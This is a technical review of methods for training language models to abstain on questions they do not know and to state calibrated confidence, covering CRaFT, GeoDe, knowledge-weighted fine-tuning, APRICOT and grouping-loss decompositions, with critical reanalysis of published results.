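The mix of training labels strongly affects how often a model refuses. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answer in both the baseline and CRaFT, although LLaMA3 was right in at least half of its samples on about half of the TriviaQA training questions. Suppose the whole pool is half known and half unknown, and a group of look-alike questions contains 70 known and 30 unknown. Drawing four unknown examples for every known one changes the ratio in this group from 70:30 to 70:120, so the model learns to refuse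 all of them. It would still answer only in groups that are more than 80% known. Some of the baseline's over-refusal may therefore come from the 4:1 mix.

Cheng and colleagues found that a model refuses more when more of its training questions are labeled "I don't know". In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share that had answers. A larger share led to more correct answers but also more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate over-refusal and wrong answers at the same time.

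### Dynamic conflict

"Dynamic conflict" occurs when a label goes out of date during training. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but usually answers "Sydney". After fine-tuning on a few hundred short factual questions, it starts to answer "Canberra". But the developer wrote the training examples before fine-tuning began, so the target answer for this question is still "I don't know", which trains the model to refuse a question it can now answer.

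To find out how common this is, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3 on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly with very high probability. They call this rehearsal training. Afterwards, the probability of the correct option had risen on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, the equivalent figure was 12%.

These figures overstate the problem because they count any rise, however small. If the probability of the correct option goes from 5% to 6%, the model will still get the question wrong. On the other MMLU questions, the probability of the correct option rose only 13% of the time, so part of the effect may just be that rehearsal evened out the model's probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA3's accuracy on MMLU only from 66.8% to 69.5%, and lowered it on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%. So fine-tuning doesn't seem to make many unknown questions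 answerable.

### CRaFT

CRaFT selects training examples in five steps.

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every training question. For open-ended questions, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to each other in meaning. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the correct option, and certainty is higher the more the probability is concentrated on one option.
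2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions with high correctness and certainty (the rehearsal), then measure correctness again.
3. Drop the unknown questions on which correctness rose, since their "I don't know" labels might go out of date.
4. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, and drop the rest.
5. Change the answers to the remaining unknown questions to "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model.

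Certainty helps with static conflict because it doesn't depend on the answer key. The model is equally uncertain about Arnaud and Bertin, so step 4 would tend to drop Arnaud and keep Bertin as an example of what to refuse.

The paper gives two different rules for dropping unknown questions, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. A figure caption describes dropping only those on which correctness rose, while the published algorithm also drops those on which it stayed the same. The algorithm's rule would remove every open-ended question that the model never got right before or after rehearsal, and these are the clearest cases of unknown questions.

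The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and refused answers, in that order.

| Model and test set | Before training | Labels from correctness alone | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 / 1.6 | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 / 0 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |
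| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |

CRaFT improves THS in every row, with the largest gain for LLaMA3 on MMLU, from 20.4 to 34.0. But it also refuses more questions and gives fewer correct answers in every row, which is odd for a method meant to reduce over-refusal. LLaMA3 on MMLU lost 10.6 points of correct answers to avoid 12.0 points of wrong ones. Under the scoring rule, this trade is worthwhile only for users whose threshold τ is above 0.47. The trade was much better for LLaMA2 on MMLU, where it is worthwhile above a τ of about 0.16.

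Zhu and colleagues also tested using certainty without the rehearsal. On TriviaQA, this reduced LLaMA3's over-refusal, raising its correct answers from 45.4% to 49.1%. But wrong answers also rose, from 13.2% to 18.0%, and THS fell from 18.8 to 12.8.

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, replaces certainty and rehearsal with gradients, which describe how each training example would change the model's parameters. It gives an "I don't know" example more weight if its gradient moves the model toward refusing unknown questions, and less if it would also move the model toward refusing known ones.

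### GeoDe

An and colleagues look for borderline questions in the model's internal states. Their method, GeoDe (for "geometric denoising"), starts by having the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state x, taken just before it answers, whether the answer will be right:

P(correct) = σ(w·x + b).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the probe learns the vector w and the number b. The states for which w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, where the predicted probability is 0.5. A state's distance from the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If ‖w‖ is 2, a question 1.5 units into the "known" side has a predicted probability of 0.95, and one 0.1 units in has a probability of 0.55.

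Known and unknown questions overlap near the probe's boundary, a region An and colleagues call the gray zone. For the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance. They therefore apply the probe to the rest of the training questions and keep only the 25% farthest from the boundary. They label each question by its side of the boundary, so a question the model answered correctly by luck becomes an example of what to refuse if it falls far into the "unknown" side.

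They score known and unknown questions separately, classifying each question by the original model's answers. The score for known questions combines the share of them that the model still answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. The score for unknown questions combines the share of them that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are for unknown questions. Both are F1 scores (the harmonic mean of the two shares), given here for TriviaQA and multiplied by 100.

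| Training labels | Llama3-8B: known | Llama3-8B: unknown | Qwen3-8B: known | Qwen3-8B: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 77.3 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| Probe's labels, gray zone included | 78.8 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| GeoDe | 80.9 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 77.4 |

GeoDe scored 2 to 4 points higher than R-Tuning on both kinds of question, so it did more than change how often the model answers. With Qwen3, the probe's labels alone did worse than R-Tuning, so the gain came from removing the gray zone. An and colleagues acknowledge that the model still refuses too much. When they gave a model documents containing the answers, it answered 51.5% of the questions correctly after training with this version of GeoDe, compared with 61.0% after R-Tuning.

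### Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) presents a method that keeps every training question but lets some count for less. The model, Llama 3.2-3B, answers each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and a second model judges the answers. The knowledge score s is the share that are right. During fine-tuning, the loss on that question has the weight

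w = (5s + 1) / 6,

which is 1 for a question the model always gets right and 1/6 for one it always gets wrong. The training target is the correct answer in both cases, but if s is 0, a special "I don't know" token follows it. This is similar to padding in R-Tuning, except that one correct answer in five is enough to avoid the tag.

The model always answers before adding the tag, so needless tags are easy to count. The table compares the method with R-Tuning on HaluEval (general knowledge), MedQA (medical exams) and SciQ (science exams).

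| Answers tagged "I don't know" | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, R-Tuning | 50.2% | 75.3% | 44.4% |
| Correct answers, knowledge-weighted | 11.4% | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers, R-Tuning | 89.5% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Wrong answers, knowledge-weighted | 56.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |

Needless tags fell sharply, but so did useful ones. On SciQ, almost four in five wrong answers came without a warning. Treating the tag as a confidence score with two values gives a rough AUROC. From R-Tuning to the knowledge-weighted method, it rises from 0.70 to 0.72 on HaluEval and from 0.57 to 0.65 on MedQA, but falls from 0.65 to 0.59 on SciQ. The knowledge-weighted method is therefore clearly better at separating right from wrong answers only on MedQA. Much of the reduction in needless tags comes from using the tag less often.

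This result is expected given the training data. On HaluEval, 48% of the training questions have a score of 0, but they have only 19% of the total weight. Even with equal weights, needless tags on HaluEval fell from R-Tuning's 50.2% to 22.3%, so most of the improvement came from requiring five failures instead of one. Weighting the questions then halved the rate again.

Keeping the answer also makes over-refusal less harmful, because the reader can still use an answer that was tagged needlessly. When training replaced the whole answer with the "I don't know" token, the share of correct answers on MedQA fell from 18.5% to 7.5%.

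### What it costs to drop borderline questions

Each of these remedies brings back a graded quantity: certainty in CRaFT, distance from the boundary in GeoDe, and the share of correct samples in knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. They use it to select or weight examples, but the target remains binary. In knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, for instance, the target is an answer without a tag whether the question's score is 0.2 or 1.

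CRaFT and GeoDe discard many of the questions on which the decision to answer is hardest, and there is a theoretical case for doing so. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that when a label's true probability is close to one half, it hardly matters which label a classifier predicts, since both are wrong about equally often. Under the scoring rule, if an answer has a 55% chance of being right and τ is 0.5, the expected score for answering is only 0.05 higher than for abstaining.

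But this argument depends on the threshold. At τ = 0.85, answering the same question loses 0.30 on average, and answering and abstaining now score about the same on questions the model gets right about 85% of the time. A model trained only on clear cases has seen no examples between them that show where to stop answering.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) provides some evidence that borderline examples are useful. It sorted facts by how well a model knew them and found that fine-tuning on only the best-known facts did not give the best results. Including facts the model knew less reliably ("MaybeKnown") was important for handling such facts at test time. The experiment trained models to answer rather than abstain, so it applies to refusal training only by analogy.

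An and colleagues used Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA to test how much to drop. The score is the harmonic mean of the scores for known and unknown questions.

| Share of examples kept (farthest from the boundary) | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 68.1 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 75.4 |

The paper attributes the low scores for the smaller training sets to a lack of data. That may be right, but those sets also contain only the most clear-cut questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

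They also trained the model on only the quarter of examples nearest the boundary, and it scored 73.2, compared with 63.2 for prompting without training. If these examples were mostly noise, the score would probably have been much lower. Training may have helped because the labels came from the probe and so followed a consistent rule, even where the probe was often wrong about the answers.

CRaFT also tends to discard unknown questions that the model gets wrong with confidence, because it keeps those with the lowest certainty. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its training data may include no example that teaches it to refuse that question, although a confident mistake is especially likely to mislead a reader.

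Neither Zhu and colleagues nor An and colleagues report how often their trained models refuse borderline test questions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports this for knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which keeps borderline questions in the training data. On new questions from the same datasets, the share of answers tagged "I don't know" fell steadily as the knowledge score rose, even though the training labels only separated questions with zero correct answers from those with at least one.

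## How does the average accuracy of a group of questions become a confidence label?

If a model answers 100 questions of the same type and gets 40 right, a developer can label all 100 answers "40%" and train the model to reproduce that label. This produces a graded confidence target from right-or-wrong marks alone, with only one answer per question. The developer has to decide which questions belong in a group.

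### Labeling arithmetic by sub-task

Lin and colleagues generated arithmetic questions with a program, so they knew the type of every question. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, such as adding, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below some limit. They divided the tasks into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format ("1000" or "1,000"). GPT-3 did much better on some sub-tasks than on others, and the confidence labels had to reflect these differences.

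They trained on the Add-subtract set, which has just over 100 sub-tasks:

1. Draw 100 random questions from each sub-task, about 10,000 in all.
2. Have GPT-3 answer every question once, choosing the likeliest token at each step.
3. Calculate the share of right answers in each sub-task.
4. Attach that share, as a percentage, to every answer in the sub-task, right or wrong.
5. Fine-tune GPT-3 to write the percentage when given the question and its own answer.

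An average over 100 answers measures accuracy on the sub-task fairly precisely, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. It can still be a bad label for an individual answer, as in the earlier example of 10 × 10 = 100. In a sample of their labeled data, the correct answer to "What is 7 less than 58?" has a label of 44%, and the correct rounding of 57,368 to the nearest 100 has a label of 19%.

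GPT-3's answer is part of the input in step 5, so training on a wrong answer doesn't teach the model to give it. Methods that train a model to write both the answer and the confidence can teach it wrong answers. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), which fine-tunes a model on phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", notes that including wrong answers in the training data may improve the model's confidence estimates but make its answers worse.

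Lin and colleagues also tried words instead of numbers. They sorted the sub-task accuracies into five intervals of 20 percentage points, named each one, and treated each name as the midpoint of its interval (10%, 30% and so on). Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 didn't need the ordinary meaning of the words to learn the labels.

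### How the confidence held up on other arithmetic

Lin and colleagues tested whether the confidence transferred to the two shifted sets: Multi-answer, whose questions have several correct answers, and Multiply-divide. They compared the group-trained model with their version of P(True), for which they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same kind of sample but labeled each answer "True" or "False". The table's other two rows show the probability that GPT-3 assigns to its answer without fine-tuning, and a constant confidence chosen to do best on the training set.

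In the table, the number before the slash is the Brier score multiplied by 100, and the number after it is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, over bins with equal numbers of answers. Lower is better for both.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on sub-task accuracy, writes a number | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| Trained on True/False outcomes | 33.7 / 38.4 | 11.7 / 7.1 |
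| Probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| Constant | 34.1 / 31.1 | 15.3 / 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, the group-trained model was clearly the best. It was still underconfident, because GPT-3 got these questions right much more often than the training questions. On Multiply-divide, the outcome-trained model did better than the group-trained model on both measures, and the untrained probabilities had the best Brier score. The group-trained model's calibration gap was more than twice that of the constant. Lin and colleagues conclude that the group-trained model's calibration generalizes reasonably well to both sets, which is hard to reconcile with the Multiply-divide figures.

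The constant's scores contain some more information. If the constant is c and the average accuracy on a test set is a, its Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (a − c)²,

and its calibration gap is the distance between a and c. Solving for both gives a constant of about 26%, which is the average accuracy in training, and average accuracies of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide.

A constant fitted to the test questions themselves would therefore score 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. The group-trained model does slightly better than this on Multi-answer and slightly worse on Multiply-divide. It did well mainly because it became more confident when the questions got easier. Its calibration gap on Multi-answer was 16.4 points, so its average confidence there must have been at least 41%, although its training labels averaged only 26%.

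This depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, the group-trained model's Brier score on Multi-answer rose from 22.0 to 36.3, and its calibration gap of 40.7 points was slightly worse than the constant's 39.5. They point out that labels above 50% were very rare in this training set, while most Multi-answer tasks needed such labels. A model that writes only percentages it has seen in training will have trouble with that change. The outcome-trained model did even worse, with a Brier score of 43.9.

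### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the labels

The models in the first two rows of the table also differ in how they express confidence and in when training stopped, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using group-level targets instead of right-or-wrong outcomes.

The group-trained model writes its confidence as a number, while the outcome-trained model's confidence is the probability of the token "True". This difference in the form of the output can matter a lot. The version with words trained on the same sub-task accuracies, rounded to five levels, and had Brier scores of 29.0 on Multi-answer and 12.7 on Multiply-divide. Switching from numbers to words removes more than half of the difference in Brier score between the group-trained and outcome-trained models on both test sets.

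These figures also explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. The main table gives the verbalized model Brier scores of 22.0 and 15.5, but a later table comparing it with simpler alternatives gives 29.0 and 12.7. The appendix shows that the main table reports the version with numbers, while the later table reports the version with words. Lin and colleagues write that words and numbers perform similarly, but a difference of 7 points on Multi-answer is large for this experiment.

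The rules for stopping training also differed. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 gets one right and the other wrong, so both answers are labeled 50%. A model that gives 100% to the right answer and 0% to the wrong one has a perfect Brier score of 0, but training penalizes it for missing the label. If training pulls both confidences to 50%, the Brier score rises to 0.25. Lin and colleagues saw this effect in their data. After a while, the model kept getting closer to the labels, but its Brier score on the training answers stopped improving or got worse, so they stopped training after about 2,700 of the 10,000 examples.

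The outcome-trained model has no such signal. Its labels are the outcomes themselves, so its fit to the labels is the same as its fit to the outcomes. Lin and colleagues suspect that it did badly on Multi-answer because it overfitted to the training set. If they are right, the group-trained model did better there partly because it had a better stopping rule. Checking the outcome-trained model on held-out addition and subtraction questions might have given it a comparable rule.

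A cleaner experiment would have both models write a number and vary only the labels. This is technically possible, since *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score to train a model to write percentages, comparing them with outcomes rather than group accuracies.

### What GPT-3 learned from the labels

Written confidence did much better on Multi-answer than the probability the model gives to its answer, and on Multiply-divide the errors of the two measures were only moderately correlated across sub-tasks. These results are evidence against one of several explanations Lin and colleagues considered for the transfer, that the model had just learned to write out that probability.

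The model might instead have learned simple rules, such as being less confident when the numbers are long. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier score was 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, where a constant confidence did better, at 15.3. They compared it with the fine-tuned model that states its confidence in words, which scored 29.0 and 12.7, so that model beat the logistic regression by less than a point on Multi-answer. The version that uses numbers beat the logistic regression by almost 8 points on Multi-answer and by 2 on Multiply-divide.

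The regression was also at a disadvantage to GPT-3, which had been exposed to all these operations in pre-training. The training set has no multiplication, so the regression couldn't learn how much harder multiplication is than addition. The experiment is good evidence against these particular rules, but a rule that drew on general knowledge of arithmetic, such as that multiplying long numbers is hard, might have done better.

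Lin and colleagues then looked for signs that GPT-3 already represented something relevant before fine-tuning. They took embeddings of the questions and answers, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether each answer was right. The probe scored 31.2 on Multi-answer and 14.0 on Multiply-divide, a little better than the constant on both. The embeddings came from another version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, but the researchers expect similar results from the original model.

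Lin and colleagues' last check used no fine-tuning. They put labeled examples from the training set into the prompt, drawing new ones for every test question, and computed the confidence as a weighted average of the five most likely tokens. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few examples and began to improve at 25. With 50, it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. They argue that the model must have been using features it already had, because 50 examples cover too little of the range of arithmetic for it to learn new ones.

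The evidence for existing features is fairly good, but it doesn't establish what they represent. All the answers in a sub-task have the same label, so GPT-3 could match the labels perfectly by recognizing the type of question, without checking any answers. Its stated confidence would then reflect its typical accuracy on that type of question, which is useful but falls far short of detecting a mistake in a particular answer.

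### APRICOT

Most questions don't come with a type and a difficulty level, so *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) forms the groups automatically. Its method, APRICOT (auxiliary prediction of confidence targets), also leaves the model that answers the questions unchanged. A much smaller second model reads the question and the answer and predicts how likely the answer is to be right. APRICOT therefore works for commercial models that give users only text.

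1. Ask the target model, whose confidence is of interest, about 12,000 training questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Convert each question into an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. Group the questions with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions of points and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. The smallest cluster allowed has three questions.
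4. Calculate the target model's accuracy a in each cluster.
5. Train the second model, based on the language model DeBERTaV3, to output a confidence c for each question and answer that minimizes (c − a)².

One cluster has three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the target model gets two of them right, the confidence target for all three answers is 67%.

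To check the clusters, Ulmer and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions within them. The average similarity was 0.60 for TriviaQA and 0.70 for CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, compared with 0.00 for random pairs. But questions on a similar topic needn't be equally hard. One TriviaQA cluster contains questions about the name of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the game IBM's Deep Blue played. One CoQA cluster consists of variations on "Did she have any children?", whose difficulty depends on the passage, which the clustering leaves out.

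Most clusters have only about three questions, so the targets bunch around 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The standard error of an accuracy measured on three answers can be as high as 29 percentage points, compared with 5 for Lin and colleagues' groups of 100. Ulmer and colleagues cite a proof that grouping by nearest neighbors gives perfect calibration in the limit of infinite data, but clusters of three are far from that limit. They chose the minimum cluster size that best balanced having similar questions in each cluster against having a wide range of targets.

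### Cluster accuracy against right-or-wrong outcomes

Ulmer and colleagues also trained the second model on whether each individual answer was correct (binary targets). This avoids the main problem with Lin and colleagues' comparison, because both versions read the same text and output the same kind of number. Ulmer and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each version. The target models were Vicuna v1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5. Each cell lists the result for binary targets first and cluster targets second.

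| Target model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.16 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 44% | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.14 / 0.06 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

Cluster targets gave a lower ECE and Brier score than binary targets in all four cases. The improvement in calibration is large, with ECE falling by 0.07 to 0.12. Cluster targets were clearly better at separating right from wrong answers only with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. On CoQA the AUROCs are equal to two decimal places, and for Vicuna the paper marks the binary version's score as better.

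Binary targets therefore beat cluster targets on at most that one AUROC. Ulmer and colleagues nevertheless write that binary targets can outperform cluster targets in some settings, and recommend them where data is scarce or good embeddings aren't available. Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), presents the same results but calls binary targets only a viable alternative.

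The calibration results may exaggerate the benefit of clustering, because the two versions used different loss functions. For binary targets, Ulmer and colleagues weighted the loss so that right and wrong answers had the same total influence, however many there were of each. Such weights distort the confidence. If the true probability of being right is p and the target model's overall accuracy is π, the prediction q that minimizes the weighted loss satisfies

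q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − π) / π].

GPT-3.5 was right on 85% of the TriviaQA questions, so under the weighted loss, an answer with an 85% chance of being right should get a confidence of only 50%. The loss for cluster targets was not weighted this way.

The weights can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CoQA was 55%, so the weights would shift a typical confidence on that dataset by only about 5 points, yet the ECE was 0.13 with binary targets and 0.02 with cluster targets. The model trained on binary targets may also have fitted the training outcomes too closely, as Lin and colleagues suspected of their outcome-trained model. Averaging over even three answers makes the targets less extreme and might reduce this overfitting. Training with the same unweighted loss on both kinds of target would show how much of the gain comes from the clusters.

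Always giving 85% confidence for GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers would result in a Brier score of about 0.13. Cluster targets scored 0.12, barely better than this constant baseline, and binary targets scored 0.14. In the other three cases, a constant confidence would score about 0.24 or 0.25, and both kinds of target did considerably better.

APRICOT had the highest AUROC among the methods in the paper, but not always the lowest ECE. On TriviaQA, the target model's probability for its own answer had an ECE of 0.05 for Vicuna and 0.04 for GPT-3.5, both lower than APRICOT's with cluster targets. Some of the reported ECEs for verbalized confidence are even lower, but not all of these are credible. Vicuna's verbalized confidence on CoQA is reported to have an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45. Perfectly calibrated confidence can't have a Brier score above 0.25, because its expected score at confidence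 p is p(1 − p). At least one of the two figures must therefore be wrong, unless they cover different answers. Vicuna gave a usable phrase for only 66% of the questions.

### How much the second model learns from the answer

The clusters depend only on the questions, and every answer in a cluster has the same target. To test whether the second model still uses the answer, Ulmer and colleagues trained it on the questions alone. For Vicuna, this reduced AUROC from 0.83 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.82 to 0.70 on CoQA, so the answer clearly helps, though the question is enough for a moderately good prediction. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the answer made almost no difference (0.72 with it and 0.71 without).

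The answer probably matters because the clusters are small. In a cluster of n questions, each answer's outcome contributes 1/n of the target. In a cluster of three, the target is 33 percentage points higher if the answer is right than if it is wrong, so the second model can predict the target better by detecting signs of a wrong answer. In a cluster of 100, the difference is only one point.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model's accuracy on similar questions is g. Averaged over many such clusters, the target is then

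[p + (n − 1)g] / n.

With p = 0.9 and g = 0.6, this is 0.70 for n = 3 and 0.603 for n = 100. APRICOT's targets thus mix group accuracy with the individual answer's outcome, which gets about a third of the weight in the smallest clusters. Larger clusters would make the targets less noisy, but they would also weaken the training signal for the second model to use the answer.

Ulmer and colleagues tested APRICOT only on new questions from the same datasets as the training questions. They warn that the second model, like any neural network, may be vulnerable to distribution shift. Lin and colleagues' experiment is the one that tests group-level targets under a shift, and the content of its questions changed only from some kinds of arithmetic to others.

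### Other ways to form groups

Both methods put each question in only one group, which requires choosing which of its features matter. A question about the birth year of a Hungarian chemist could belong with questions about chemists, Hungarians or dates, and the target model's accuracy may differ between them. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) aims to calibrate confidence within many groups. It forms some groups by clustering embeddings, as APRICOT does, and others by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The yes-or-no groups can overlap, so the chemist question could belong to all three.

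Another option is to choose the neighbors separately for each new question. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a prompt that shows a model another model's past answers, each marked right or wrong, with a score for how similar its question is to the new one. The model then estimates the probability that the new answer is right. No one has to calculate a group average in advance, and the model can give more weight to a close match than to a question that only shares a topic.

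## What information do coarse labels discard?

When several kinds of question share one confidence label, the label doesn't show how the model's accuracy differs between them. If a model is right on 95% of one kind and 65% of another, and the two kinds are equally common, a shared label of 80% matches its average accuracy but is off by 15 points on each kind. The grouping loss measures this error.

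### Splitting the Brier score

Let s be the confidence the model states for an answer, and let q be the answer's true probability of being right. As before, q means the model's accuracy over the questions it cannot tell apart. The expected squared error for one answer is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

Now take all the answers with the same stated confidence s and call their average true probability c. Because c is the mean of q over these answers, the average of (s − q)² equals (s − c)² plus the average of (c − q)². Averaging over all values of s gives

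expected Brier score = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated model. The second is the grouping loss, the variance in true probability among answers to which the model assigns the same confidence. The third is irreducible noise, which remains even if the model's confidence always equals q.

Kull and Flach proved in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (2015) that the same three-part split holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", so the score and its parts are twice as large as those here.

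An older split, published by Allan Murphy in 1973, starts from the score for always stating the overall accuracy, adds the calibration error and subtracts the resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies from one stated confidence to another. Bröcker (2008) extended it to other proper scores in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. Outcomes are enough to estimate resolution, but grouping loss is harder to measure because nobody observes q, the true probability of a correct answer. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound by dividing the answers at each confidence level into groups and measuring how much accuracy differs between the groups, which misses any differences within them.

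### Four types of question

Suppose a test has four equally common types of question, which a model answers correctly with probability 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05. The model can tell the types apart but not the questions within a type. Here are three ways to label its answers:

| Label | Confidence for the four types | Grouping loss | Irreducible noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.1375 | 0.25 |
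| Sure/unsure, split at 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.16 |
| Per-type confidence | 0.95, 0.65, 0.35, 0.05 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |

All three are perfectly calibrated, so their ECE is zero. The noise, q(1 − q), is 0.0475 for the easiest and hardest types and 0.2275 for the two in between, for an average of 0.1375. With the sure/unsure tag, each type's q differs from its group's average by 0.15, so the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225.

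The binary tag thus removes 80% of the grouping loss of the single average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that merging confidence levels always increases this loss by exactly the variance among the merged values. For example, merging 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 adds 0.3², or 0.09.

Recalibration can't restore the information that coarse labels discard. If an overconfident model assigned 0.9 to "sure" and 0.1 to "unsure", its Brier score would be 0.17. Correcting these numbers to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower the score to 0.16, but recalibration couldn't lower it further because any number assigned to "sure" applies to both of the easier question types.

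Chen and colleagues found the same thing when they asked Mistral-7B who composed various songs and had it write out its confidence. On the scale used here, ordinary recalibration reduced its Brier score from 0.64 to 0.17 but left the grouping loss at about 0.05. They then sorted the questions into eight groups by the model's internal representations and recalibrated each group separately. The grouping loss fell to 0.004 and the Brier score to 0.13, the largest gain over ordinary recalibration in their main comparison. For the same model's confidence about birth dates, recalibrating by group improved the Brier score by only about 0.001.

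The split between grouping loss and irreducible noise depends on which questions the model can tell apart. Suppose the 65% type contains two equally common kinds of question that the model can distinguish, and it gets one kind right 90% of the time and the other 40%. Then "65%" is itself a coarse label, with a grouping loss of 0.0625 on those questions, and their irreducible noise falls from 0.2275 to 0.165.

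### What the lost detail costs a user

Under the earlier scoring rule, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − τ on average for a user with answering threshold τ. The table gives the mean score per question for a user who knows how accurate each label is and ignores answers with a negative expected score. It includes a second sure/unsure tag, split at 0.8, which marks only the easiest type of question as "sure".

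| Label | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group average | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure/unsure, split at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure/unsure, split at 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.1125 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |
| Per-type confidence | 0.3375 | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |

At τ = 0.5, the tag split at 0.5 loses nothing, because it separates exactly the questions this user wants answered from the rest. At τ = 0.8, the tag is useless because the "sure" answers are right 80% of the time, so the gain of 0.15 on each question of the easiest type cancels the loss of 0.15 on each question of the next type. A user with per-type confidence accepts only answers to the easiest type and gains 0.15 on a quarter of the questions, or 0.0375 per question on average over all questions.

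Moving the split to 0.8 gives the cautious user the full 0.0375, but the user at τ = 0.5 loses the same amount because the 65% type is no longer marked as "sure". A binary label therefore commits the model to one user's tolerance for error at training time.

Unlike a tag, a refusal also withholds the answer. At τ = 0.1, even the "unsure" answers are worth having, because they are right 20% of the time. A user who sees them averages 0.40 per question, compared with 0.35 for a user who gets "I don't know" instead.

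Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out how large this kind of loss can be. Take a set of answers with the same calibrated confidence c, and let V be the variance of their true probabilities. Compared with someone who knows each answer's true probability, a user who knows only c loses at most

½ (√(V + (c − τ)²) − |c − τ|)

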